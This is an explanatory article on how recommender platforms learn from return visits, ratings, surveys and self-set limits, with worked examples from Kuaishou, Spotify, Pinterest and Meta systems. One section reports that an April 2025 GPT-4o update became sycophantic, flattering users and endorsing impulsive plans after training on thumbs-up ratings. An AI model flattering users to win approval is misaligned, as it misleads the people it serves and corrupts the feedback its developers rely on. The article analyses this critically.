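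People demand $55 to leave an app, even though people who leave one tend to feel slightly better. They may wrongly expect to miss it, in which case their return overstates the platform's value. They may also value things that a questionnaire about mood doesn't capture, such as hearing that a friend has had a baby, in which case the well-being scores understate the platform's value. The experiments can't determine which explanation matters more.

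Retention is decent evidence that most users would rather keep a service than lose it while everyone else keeps it. It is much weaker evidence that they are glad they made a particular visit, or that they would miss the service if everyone lost it. It is probably least reliable for the people who have the most trouble stopping, who may also account for a large share of the visits a platform learns from.

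## What happens when return becomes the target

People return to platforms for many reasons, but a company can train its recommender to bring more users back whatever those reasons are. Kuaishou, Spotify and Pinterest have built systems like this, and their engineers have published the methods and some of the results. They first had to find a practical way to train on return visits, which are hard to learn from.

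### A late and noisy reward

Suppose Hanna watches a recommended recipe video on Monday and next opens the app on Thursday. The system records her return three days later, after it has made millions of other recommendations. It's also hard to tell whether the recipe video brought her back, because she watched forty other videos on Monday and may have opened the app on Thursday only because her train was late.

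Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe these difficulties at Spotify. They compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifelong health. If 60% of users normally return the next day and a new ranking raises that to 60.1%, a standard test needs, by a rough calculation, nearly four million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting the effect of a single video that contributes a hundredth of that increase would take ten thousand times as many.

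Even when recommendations have a large effect, it is hard to tell which one deserves the credit. A listener might find a podcast through search, forget it, see it again on the home page and then follow it for months. The search result may have been worth showing only because she saw the podcast again later. At Spotify, separate teams run the search page, the home page and the playlists, and each team normally optimises its own part for immediate results.

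### Return time as a reward

One answer is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones lead to more reward over time. *Returning is Believing* (2017) applied a simple form of it to recommendation. Its algorithm considers both the chance of a click now and the clicks expected later, and sometimes recommends items it is uncertain about to learn more about them. Return matters here because a user who comes back can click again. *PrefRec* (2022) describes the click as the immediate reward and return time as a hint about long-term engagement.

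*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou that uses return time itself as a reward. Eight existing models predict how a user will respond to each video, such as whether they will watch for a long time, like it or comment. Each time the app requests more videos, the system chooses eight weights, adds up the weighted predictions and shows the six videos with the highest totals. Engineers can't check these weights against a log of clicks, and the system learns them partly from how long users take to return.

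When the user returns, the system records the gap since the last request of the previous session. It tries to minimise the sum of all future gaps, with each one counting 5% less than the one before. It applies no discount within a session, so the first request gets as much credit for an early return as the last. A second model, the critic, estimates the total of future gaps from the user's current situation and the chosen weights, so the system can improve its choices without waiting for every return.

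Cai and colleagues add several corrections:

- **Noise.** The system divides the actual return time by a predicted one. Suppose that 60% of all returns happen within ten hours, and that Hanna has a 50% chance of returning that soon. Her predicted gap is then five hours, so a return after four scores 0.8, which is better than expected. For a heavier user with an 80% chance, the prediction is two hours, and the same four-hour gap scores 2, which is worse than expected.
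- **Differences between users.** The system learns separate policies for very active and less active people. *ResAct* (2022) explains the danger of ignoring such differences: if shorter gaps simply earn larger rewards, the system will concentrate on people who already visit often.
- **Delay.** The system also earns immediate rewards for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, as well as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

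The last correction brings engagement back into the objective. Cai and colleagues justify it by noting that engagement and early return are correlated, but this doesn't show that watching more causes people to return. They weight the two objectives equally, but they measure watch time in seconds, while the adjusted return time can't exceed 3, so the two may not have equal influence.

In a live test against a simpler method of searching for weights, the system's advantage grew for about 100 days. Its gains over the comparison group settled at 0.45% for app openings, 0.053% for next-day retention and 0.063% for seven-day retention. Cai and colleagues say that even a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant at this scale. The test didn't measure whether users were more satisfied. In the offline simulator, the system had beaten the same method by about 5% on next-day retention.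 That is roughly a hundred times the live gain, which is a good reason to distrust simulated users.

*AURO* (2023), another reinforcement-learning system tested on a short-video platform, addresses shifts in user behaviour during a long experiment. It too counts more time in the app as a success. Systems like this reward return in addition to engagement.

### Predicting the outcome early

The other main answer is to use a surrogate, an early signal that predicts the later outcome. Doctors do this when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to count heart attacks. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses surrogates because return visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any one recommendation.

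A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still be a bad target. People who cook a lot may save more recipes and return more often, so saves predict return. But if a designer makes the save button bigger, users may save more recipes without cooking or returning more. A surrogate works as a target only if the changes that raise it also raise the outcome.

Spotify's podcast recommender narrows the problem by predicting returns to a particular show instead of returns to the app. It scores each show by multiplying the chance that a listener will try it by the number of days they would be expected to listen in the next 60 if they did. A celebrity interview show that 10% of people would try, and then listen to on two days, scores 0.2. A history show that only 4% would try, but then listen to on ten days, scores 0.4 and ranks higher. In one experiment reported by Maystre and colleagues, this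 approach increased listening from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected.

The method can't evaluate a show released last week, because nobody has had 60 days to form a habit. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by first learning from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. The system uses those shows to make an initial forecast for a new show, then updates it every day as it collects more data on each listener.

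As a simplified example of the update, suppose half of new shows keep their listeners for an average of twelve days and half for three, so the first forecast is 7.5 days. The next day, 40% of listeners return to a show of the first kind and 20% to one of the second. If four of a show's first ten listeners return the next day, the chance that it is the first kind rises from 50% to 74%, and the forecast rises to about 9.7 days. Spotify's model does this with the whole 60-day record and tracks each forecast's uncertainty.

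Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations built from real listening records for 200 shows. An algorithm that chose shows by next-day return alone kept making serious mistakes however long it ran. The one that updated its forecasts daily did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm given all 60 days of data immediately. But when the researchers removed what it had learned from older shows, it did no better than waiting 60 days. Early returns were useful only because Spotify already had data on what had followed them for older shows.

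In a two-month live test, the comparison group used the earlier Spotify method, which had to wait for 60-day records. Each recommendation of a new show led to over 50% more listening days than in that group. Listening days across all shows were 7% higher, and people tried slightly fewer shows.

In more recent work from Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) proposes ranking content higher if the user is likely to save it and later come back to it, which at least ties the return to a specific item. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a broader search for surrogates. Pinterest's engineers studied people who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them became active at least three days a week over the next two weeks, and the engineers looked for behaviour on the day between the two periods that predicted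 the change.

Pinterest users who clicked on more pins (posts) were more likely to become regular users. But when the engineers measured clicks relative to how many pins a person had seen, and to that person's usual rate, those who clicked more were less likely to become regular users. Saving pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted regular use under both measures. A model using all the signals was only moderately accurate. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time.

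Even a carefully chosen surrogate can fail once a platform optimises it. Pinterest's engineers penalised pins that people closed within a second of opening them. The home feed's overall figures improved at first, but longer measurement showed that less active users were using Pinterest less and returning less. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. A short experiment that reported only averages would have missed the problem. Half a second was a better cut-off for these users, and the trends turned positive after the engineers adopted it.

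| System | What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, return-time reward | Next-day retention for the app | +0.053% |
| Kuaishou, return-time reward | App openings | +0.45% |
| Spotify, 60-day score | Listening that came from recommendations | +81% |
| Spotify, daily updates | Listening days per recommendation, all shows | +7% |
| Pinterest, reward for deeper sessions | Weekly active users | +0.1% |

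The Spotify figures are much larger mainly because they measure something narrower. If a recommendation leads a listener to a podcast she would otherwise have found through search, the Spotify figure rises even though she listens no more than before. Maystre and colleagues do report that a larger experiment also improved results for the whole app. The Kuaishou and Pinterest figures cover everything people do on the platform, so a single change to the ranking has less effect on them, since people have many other reasons to open the app.

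### Why maximising visits can reward moreishness

Agarwal and colleagues rank content by the utility they infer from return visits. They warn against simply maximising daily active users, because a platform could do that by making every session more moreish.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the number of visits a session directly triggers depends only on the sum of its fast and slow infectivities. In their simulations, a platform maximising visits would therefore rank items by how well they matched the sum of the user's moreishness and utility vectors. This is the same ranking they use to represent engagement, which they want to replace.

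Suppose an app's useful videos have a fast infectivity of 0.1 and a slow one of 0.4. With a base rate of 0.3, a user who sees only these videos visits 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 times per unit of time. The editors then cut the explanations short and end each video on a cliffhanger, which raises the fast infectivity to 0.3 and lowers the slow one to 0.3. Visits, the platform's main measure, rise by 25%, to 0.75 per unit of time. But each visit now gives the user 0.3 in utility instead of 0.4, so her total utility per unit of time falls from 0.24 to 0.225.

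Counting active days instead of visits would help somewhat, because someone who opens the app five times on Tuesday would add only one active day. But if her urge to open the app lasts overnight, she would return on Wednesday and add another.

Return can therefore be useful evidence about utility but a poor goal. A platform that uses it as evidence tries to work out why a visit happened and to discount visits caused by impulse. Once return becomes the goal, all visits count equally whatever caused them, so the system will favour whichever cause is easiest to increase.

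How much the signal degrades depends on what the platform can change. Suppose a team tests many changes to a feed and keeps those that raise visits most. Each change affects visits partly through the value of the content and partly through its pull. If the two effects are independent and normally distributed with equal standard deviations, value accounts for half of the average gain in visits from the changes the team keeps. If the standard deviation of pull is twice that of value, value accounts for only a fifth. If stronger pull also tends to come with lower value, with a correlation of −0.6, the changes the team keeps will on average make the content slightly less valuable.

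Before the team began tuning the feed for return, the same data could have been good evidence of what users want in the long run. If the feed's videos had all been about equally hard to resist, differences in return would have come mostly from how much users valued them. To keep return informative, a platform could give some users a feed that it never tunes for return, and learn from when they come back.

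### Tastes that follow the feed

So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed, but recommendations may change them. In a model presented in 2021, researchers at Facebook assume that people drift slightly towards the kinds of item they already like and away from those they don't. The recommender learns from their reactions and shows more of what they like, which causes more drift. The researchers prove that this process has no resting point without outside intervention, and they call the result preference amplification.

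A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose Hanna's feed contains only true crime and cookery. Let x be how strongly she prefers true crime, starting at 0.2, and let true crime's share of the feed be 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is about 60% at first. Each week, x rises by a tenth of the gap between the two shares. After twenty weeks, true crime fills about 91% of her feed. If the app had shown her equal amounts of both, her taste wouldn't have changed.

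The platform's early guess that she wanted true crime would have helped make her want it. But because she kept coming back as the feed filled with true crime, the platform might conclude that it had simply discovered what she wanted. Asking her wouldn't fully settle the matter, because her considered judgement may have changed too. She might now sincerely value true crime, and the model offers no way to judge whether she should regret that.

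The Facebook researchers assume the drift instead of measuring it, so their simulations can't show how far real tastes move. In an experiment on a large video service, they ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for people who had consistently seen a lot of them, and overall engagement rose by 2%. This suggests that the system had been showing these people more of such videos than was good even for engagement. The published summary doesn't report retention or satisfaction, and the result could have been the same even if nobody's tastes had changed.

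### What it costs a user to steer

Users can push back by refusing content, as in Shirali's example of the listener who wants calm music but also likes a distracting singer. Shirali gives an exact condition for when refusing is worth the effort. The condition covers the difficult case where the system doesn't favour calm music by default because too many other listeners really want the singer.

Suppose a calm track is worth b to her and a track by the singer is worth a, where b is larger. If she refuses the singer, she gives up a now to get b later. This is worthwhile only if she looks ahead by more than b/(b − a) interactions. If calm music is worth 10, she has to look more than five interactions ahead when the singer is worth 8, and more than twenty when the singer is worth 9.5. Steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she wants, because she gives up almost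 as much with each refusal as the improvement will bring.

The extra click that Shirali proposes helps because it lets the listener show what she wants while giving up less music. With the same listening times as before (ten minutes for the singer and four for calm music) and a penalty of 0.2 per click, the horizon falls from five interactions to 3.5 in the first case and from twenty to 12.8 in the second. She clicks whenever the singer comes up, and still listens to him nearly 40% of the time.

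Shirali's algorithm maximises listening time, but the framework allows other objectives. If a platform maximised return visits, a user would have to refuse whatever brought her back most often, perhaps by staying away on evenings when she would have liked to visit. That would probably be a bigger sacrifice than skipping a song. It would also make her visits harder to interpret, because a platform that didn't consider that she might be staying away deliberately would conclude that she hadn't valued her last session.

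### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

Chatbot companies also learn from users' reactions, which can mislead them. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained what had gone wrong with the update. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

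OpenAI also relied on user reactions when it decided to launch the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI later said that launching it was the wrong decision. It said that trials with small groups of users look at ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, but it didn't publish return rates.

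The evidence about return comes from a November 2025 New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries. Citing OpenAI employees, they reported that people in the trial had been more likely to come back to the new version daily. If so, return helped justify the launch, though neither account says OpenAI used it as a training reward.

Ratings and daily returns would then have agreed, and both would have been misleading. Flattery can make someone press the thumbs-up button and also want to talk again tomorrow. Two signals that share a weakness provide much less reassurance than two independent ones. A brief trial would also have captured mainly quick returns, which are the weakest evidence of utility in the two-speed model.

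In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Monthly return is better evidence than daily return, since a passing impulse is less likely to explain it. But someone who returns every day for reassurance, and feels more anxious each month, would count as a success on all three measures.

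### X's turn to reading time

X took a different approach in October 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk announced one model that better predicts how long a person will view a post and another that finds posts people read to the end. X hasn't disclosed how much weight it gives these predictions compared with likes, replies and reposts.

Reading time has some advantages over replies, which can come from people who object to a post. X can also measure it within seconds and link it to a single post, while return is hard to use because it comes later and is difficult to trace to any one post. But reading time still only measures engagement within a visit. People can read an infuriating story to the end as easily as a helpful one, and a very short post is easy to finish whatever its quality.

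Musk also shared a chart of the total seconds people spend actively on X each day, which he said was reaching new highs almost daily. Nobody has independently verified the figures. Even if they are right, total time can rise while a platform loses users. If 100 people spend 20 minutes a day on a platform, the total is 2,000 minutes. If 20 of them leave and the other 80 start spending 26 minutes each, the total rises to 2,080.

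## How surveys, ratings and commitments add the missing information

A platform can't tell from Hanna's reading time whether she was glad of her evening. It can't tell from her return either, since Zou and colleagues note that people may come back out of habit or for lack of alternatives. It needs a second signal that reflects utility and impulse in different proportions from the first. It could ask her, use her ratings, or look at what she decides in advance, such as a limit on her own viewing.

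### Two mixtures of the same ingredients

Anwar and colleagues build a recommender on this idea. In their model, each item has an enrichment, which is its inherent value to a particular user, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. Both affect what the user chooses and how she rates it afterwards, but with different weights:

choice score = c · enrichment + (1 − c) · temptation

rating score = f · enrichment + (1 − f) · temptation

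The crucial assumption is that f is larger than c. Anwar and colleagues argue that people usually think more when they rate something than when they pick it. In the table, c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, typical values in their simulations.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery lesson | 6 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| Celebrity clip | 5 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Hanna would pick the celebrity clip and also rate it higher, although the lesson is worth more to her. Combining her choice and rating correctly ranks the lesson first. With these weights, enrichment equals 1.5 times the rating score minus 0.5 times the choice score, which is 6 for the lesson and 5 for the clip.

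The calculation works well only if the two mixtures differ clearly. If f were 0.35, the platform would have to multiply the rating score by 7.5 and subtract 6.5 times the choice score. An error of 0.1 in the rating would then shift the estimate by 0.75, compared with 0.15 in the earlier example. If f and c were equal, the rating would add no information.

The platform doesn't know the weights either. If it wrongly assumed that ratings reflect only enrichment, it could still match all four scores in the table by choosing suitable values for temptation, and it would conclude that the clip is better for Hanna. Anwar and colleagues' full model restricts the possibilities by describing many users and items with short vectors. But their theorem is about what to recommend and doesn't show that ratings and choices determine the weights.

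### Why the outside option changes the recommendation

Knowing an item's enrichment isn't enough to decide whether to show it, because the user may ignore it or have something better to do. A member of Anwar's team, for example, left *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched for four months before seeing it on a 15-hour flight.

If P is the chance that the user picks an item over her outside option, recommending it gives her an expected enrichment of

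P · (the item's enrichment) + (1 − P) · (the average enrichment of her outside options)

Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution. If the scores of Hanna's outside options have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, she would take the celebrity clip about 98% of the time and the cookery lesson about 19% of the time.

| Average enrichment of outside options | If the app shows the lesson | If the app shows the clip |
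|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

When Hanna's alternatives are poor, the app should show the clip, because she would turn down the lesson for something worse than the clip. When her alternatives are good, it should show the lesson, mainly because she will usually ignore it and choose one of them instead. In the last row, the app should show nothing.

Anwar and colleagues prove that picking the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round is also the best strategy over many rounds. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except the user's current outside option. They also show that an extra recommendation can do harm. For example, if the app showed the clip next to the lesson, Hanna would take the clip.

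### Estimating enrichment and temptation

To estimate the model, a platform needs to know what it showed each user, what the user chose and how she rated it. The estimator adjusts the vectors and weights to reduce two errors together. One is the gap between predicted and actual ratings. The other arises whenever the model gives an option the user passed over a higher choice score than the one she took. (The published formula gives this second error the wrong sign, presumably a misprint.)

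The platform can see that Hanna left but not what she left to do. Anwar and colleagues suggest using short surveys to ask users how enriching their time off the platform is. They also assume that an outside option's enrichment is independent of its choice score. This assumption is awkward because enrichment is part of the choice score. For the two to be independent, more enriching outside options must be less tempting by just enough to offset their extra enrichment.

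A simulation tested the method on 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm chose 15 items per round for 50 rounds. The method gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks, even when it had to estimate the model from past data. When the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the outside options, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings because it kept users away from those options.

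A second test used MovieLens, a site where people rate films. Its dataset has 32 million ratings but no record of which films people were recommended or chose to watch. Anwar and colleagues therefore constructed the choices by treating each sampled rating as a viewing decision, using a ratings-based recommender to fill in the films on offer, and counting any film outside their sample as an outside option. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect no temptation.

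Their method beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks over 50 simulated rounds. But the researchers treated the fitted model as the truth and gave the algorithm full access to it, and they had already proved that the method is optimal under those conditions. Although the ratings came from real people, nobody in the test chose a film. The result is therefore little evidence that the method would work on a real service.

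### What reported utility can show about session length

A platform can also use surveys to find out what kind of content it has, without ranking anything by the answers. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can't tell from the length of a session whether impulse or interest kept the user there. They prove that it can tell if it also asks users how good each session was and compares their answers with the session lengths.

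The table shows the expected utility of a session of a given length in two feeds with the same distribution of session lengths. As before, an item is worth 3 while the user is interested, and the outside option is worth 1 per item.

| Items in the session | Moreishness 0.9, span 0.8 | Moreishness 0.8, span 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 22.3 |
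| 30 | −5.7 | 38.7 |

In the first feed, the expected number of wanted items never exceeds nine, however long the session, while each extra item takes another unit of the user's time. In the second feed, most of the extra items in a long session are ones she wanted.

The theorem covers three cases, where v is an item's value and W is the value of the outside option:

- If span is greater than moreishness, utility eventually rises with session length. If v is also more than 2W, it rises from the start.
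- If moreishness is greater than span, utility eventually falls. If v is also less than 2W, it falls from the start.
- If they are equal, utility rises with length only if v is more than 2W. Half of any additional items are then wanted, so two more items bring a gain of v and cost 2W.

The platform could therefore infer from a rise followed by a fall that its content is valuable but hard to stop watching. It would then have reason to keep the content and help people leave sooner, for example by turning off autoplay.

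The theorem assumes that all the sessions come from users with the same p, q and v. If keen fans have long sessions and casual visitors have short ones, the pooled answers could rise with session length even if each fan regrets their longest sessions. The platform should therefore compare sessions by the same person. It should also ask whether the visit was a good use of time, since a user who reports only how much she enjoyed the videos leaves out what she missed while watching, such as a phone call.

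Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how much time they want to spend. If Hanna wants five videos on average and watches fourteen, the platform can infer a moreishness of 0.9 from the nine unwanted videos and a span of 0.8 from the five wanted ones. But the platform shouldn't simply minimize unwanted viewing, because that would be zero if she never came.

### Calibrating other behaviour with one trusted signal

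Surveys cover few items, so some researchers look for a logged behaviour that they can trust almost as much as a survey answer. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call such a behaviour an anchor. They used Twitter's "See less often" button, which people could press on a notification about a tweet, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

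In a simple case, suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and never on the ones they do. If they press it on 0.7% of the notifications they clicked, then 0.7/2 = 35% of the clicked notifications weren't valued and 65% were. If they press it on only 0.14% of the notifications they replied to, then 0.14/2 = 7% of those weren't valued and 93% were. Engineers can therefore use one trusted button to weight every other action, instead of guessing how many clicks a reply is worth.

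The simple calculation assumes that clicking doesn't itself make people more likely to press the button. On Twitter it did, probably because people opened a tweet to find out whether they wanted it. When the researchers left this out of their model, a click lowered the estimated chance that the user valued the notification from an assumed 50% to 32%. When they included it, they got more plausible results:

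| What the user did | Estimated chance that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked it inside the app | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |

The model's estimate also depends on whether the notification brought the person into the app or they were already there. It is 91% if someone opened a notification from the home screen and then used Twitter for a long time, but only 64% if they clicked it inside the app and then stayed a long time.

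Besides the anchor, the method needs an assumption about which notifications users value. Milli and colleagues compared randomly sent notifications with ones the algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They describe this step as a heuristic that needs care. They judged the model mainly by whether its estimates looked sensible, and had added the link between clicking and the button after an earlier version looked wrong. Comparing the estimates with survey answers, which they recommend but didn't do, would be a better test.

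The figure for replies is a reason for doubt, because replies were the one action in the later study of X that wasn't clearly associated with people's own values. Someone who enjoys arguing may reply angrily and never press "See less often", and the model would then count the argument as valued. Likewise, if Hanna regrets the cliffhangers she chose on impulse but never presses the button on one, the anchor can't reveal her regret.

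### Surveys in the ranking of Reels

Platforms have a commercial reason to use such signals. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop concluded that platforms can raise retention further by adding quality measures and surveys about individual items to a ranking by predicted engagement. Anwar and colleagues note that the workshop paper also proposes using the diversity of engagement. The workshop paper's most concrete evidence includes Facebook's two-year test of quality filters.

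Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system for short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen users one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for who receives the question and who answers it. It converts each answer to a yes or a no, then trains a small model to predict these results from the main system's existing predictions and some additional features. Videos with a high predicted match to a person's interests get a modest boost in the ranking, and others move down.

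Weighting matters because heavy users may be more willing to answer surveys. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users about a video. If 100 heavy users answer and 70% of them like it, while 20 light users answer and 30% of them like it, the raw average is 63%. Counting each light user's answer five times gives 50%, which is right if the people who answered are typical of their group. Bakhshi and colleagues, also at Meta, describe a more elaborate version that estimates each person's chance of answering from their age group, region, activity and time on the platform. Weighting of this kind cannot correct for a person's mood that evening or for people who were too annoyed to answer.

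Social Media Today reported that the surveys had raised Meta's "alignment" with users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%. Meta's own account doesn't contain that comparison. It gives three measures of how well a model predicts survey answers:

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of confirmed matches that the model found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
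| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The reported rise seems to mix two different measures, because 48.3% is the old precision and the only figure above 70% is the new accuracy. Precision alone rose by about 15 percentage points.

Meta's figures also imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched people's interests. A rule that predicted "no match" every time would then have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. The new model is clearly better than that. All three measures describe how well Meta predicts survey answers, but they don't measure how much of the feed people wanted to see.

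Meta tested the model in its live feed with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta, the source of all these figures, says retention also improved but doesn't say by how much. The rise in ratings is encouraging but not surprising, since Meta trained the model to predict answers to a similar question. Interest ratings also miss some of what users want, because a video can match someone's interests very well and still keep her up too late.

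Complaints are a somewhat more independent check. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model that corrects for bias in who answers and is meant to limit bad experiences. After a platform launched it, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. People file reports and dislikes without being asked, so these results don't depend on who chose to answer a survey.

### When to ask, and what people leave out

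Bakhshi and colleagues asked their question directly after a video so that people would answer while the experience and their emotions were fresh, which reduces errors of memory. But people who still feel tempted when they rate a video may give temptation nearly as much weight in their answers as in their choices. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, f would then be closer to c, and the rating would be less useful as a second signal. Asking the next morning would probably produce more considered answers, but there would be fewer of them and they would rely on vaguer memories.

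The wording matters too. Bakhshi and colleagues compared people's stated likelihood of returning for similar posts with answers to two other questions.

| Type of content | Correlation with "worth your time" | Correlation with "matches your interests" |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation, learning and DIY | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Celebrities, technology and fashion | 0.51 | 0.65 |

They take this as a sign that their question captures a broader range of value. A less favourable interpretation is that people intend to return for celebrity videos partly because the videos interest them, whether or not they find them worth the time. If so, intended return reflects a mix of interest and utility that varies by topic. A platform that wants to measure utility would do better to ask users whether their time was well spent.

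Surveys can also separate what people watch from what they want more of by asking about each. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a survey of thousands of American users of a video service, who were asked about labels a language model had written for their interests. Over 80% said the label summarised their viewing very or extremely closely, while 71% were strongly interested in seeing more of the topic. The gap suggests that a label can describe what someone watches more accurately than what she wants to watch, though the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from impulsive viewing.

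Flattering answers are a more serious problem for the two-mixture method, because they add a third ingredient. Suppose Hanna adds 2 points to the cookery lesson's rating because cooking seems a respectable hobby. The formula multiplies the error by 1.5, so the lesson's estimated enrichment rises from 6 to 9. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because she would exaggerate those too. The platform would need a signal that requires her to give something up.

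### Commitments as evidence

A self-set limit is a signal of this kind. If Hanna decides on Sunday that the app should close after 30 minutes on weekdays, she gives up some viewing she will want on Tuesday night. She decides this away from the feed, and usually nobody else sees it. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who received a limit-setting tool were still using it after several weeks, so these choices can express a lasting wish.

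Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching how many people adopt such tools as the platform changes. If a new ranking increases viewing and more users then add breaks to their feeds, the platform can infer that it has raised engagement while making users worse off. The platform could also compare how often people override their viewing limits for different topics. If they often do so for cliffhangers but rarely for cooking shows, cliffhangers are probably more moreish, and the platform could stop treating viewing beyond the limit as a reason to recommend more of them.

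Breaks can also reveal impulse among people who haven't asked for breaks. Suppose the app occasionally interrupts a session at random, and each interruption gives control to System 2. In the feed with a moreishness of 0.9 and a span of 0.8, Hanna sees an average of fourteen items per visit and has already had enough after each of the last ten, so 71% of interruptions would end her visit. In the feed with those numbers swapped, only 36% would. Without an interruption, the chance that she leaves after any item is 7% in both feeds. The inference depends on knowing how breaks affect people. If some leave because the interruption irritates them, the platform will overestimate moreishness.

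People can also commit to topics instead of times. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a video recommender that shows users a written profile of their interests and lets them correct it. Of the inferred interests that users rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed but weren't interested in, and 29% reflected passing interests. When users added an interest, the system showed them a matching video the same day in 79.6% of cases. Unlike a time limit, which shows only that a person wants less content, a request like this tells the platform which content she wants.

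The main weakness of commitments is that few people make them. According to Cunningham and colleagues' workshop paper, people seldom use controls over ranking, but when they do, their choices agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Someone who sets no limit may be content, may not know the tool exists, or may have given up on it. Commitments can also be too ambitious, like a queue full of worthy films. A limit that Hanna sets and keeps is therefore better evidence than one she removes the next evening, although removing it could mean that she gave in or that the limit was too strict.

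### Checking a return-based estimate

A platform that has fitted Agarwal and colleagues' two-speed model could use a survey to test whether the slow effect is utility. It would choose sessions at random, ask people the next day whether they were glad of the time they spent, and compare their answers with the model's estimates. It should compare sessions by the same person, because otherwise cheerful people who visit often could produce a correlation by themselves.

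The slow component should predict these answers better than the fast one. If the fast one predicts them better, the model's labels are swapped, an error the platform can't detect from visit times alone. The slow component should also predict the answers better than clicks and watch time do. Otherwise, the platform has gained nothing by waiting for people to return.

This check needs far fewer survey answers than building a recommender from surveys alone. If people were glad of 60% of the sessions with high estimated utility and 50% of those with low estimated utility, about 400 answers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the test for twenty kinds of content would take about 16,000 answers, roughly a quarter of the number Bakhshi and colleagues collected for their question about returning. Separate tests are worthwhile because the slow effect could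 be utility for one kind of content, such as cookery, and habit for another, such as cliffhangers.

Surveys, ratings and commitments are most useful when they conflict with return visits. If Hanna returns for weeks after watching cliffhangers in bed, but says she regrets those evenings and keeps a limit on them, the platform should attribute the lasting effect on her visits to habit. If she is very glad she watched the video about the dripping tap but doesn't return sooner after it, the platform should raise its estimate of that video's utility above what her visits suggest.

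A platform can easily lose this evidence through its own launch decisions. Meta reports that every use of its survey model that it tried and deployed improved retention. If a company keeps a survey-based change only when retention rises, it discards changes that people liked but that brought them back less often. Those changes would show where return visits are misleading. To keep the check independent, the company should keep some survey answers out of training and examine them even for changes it doesn't launch.
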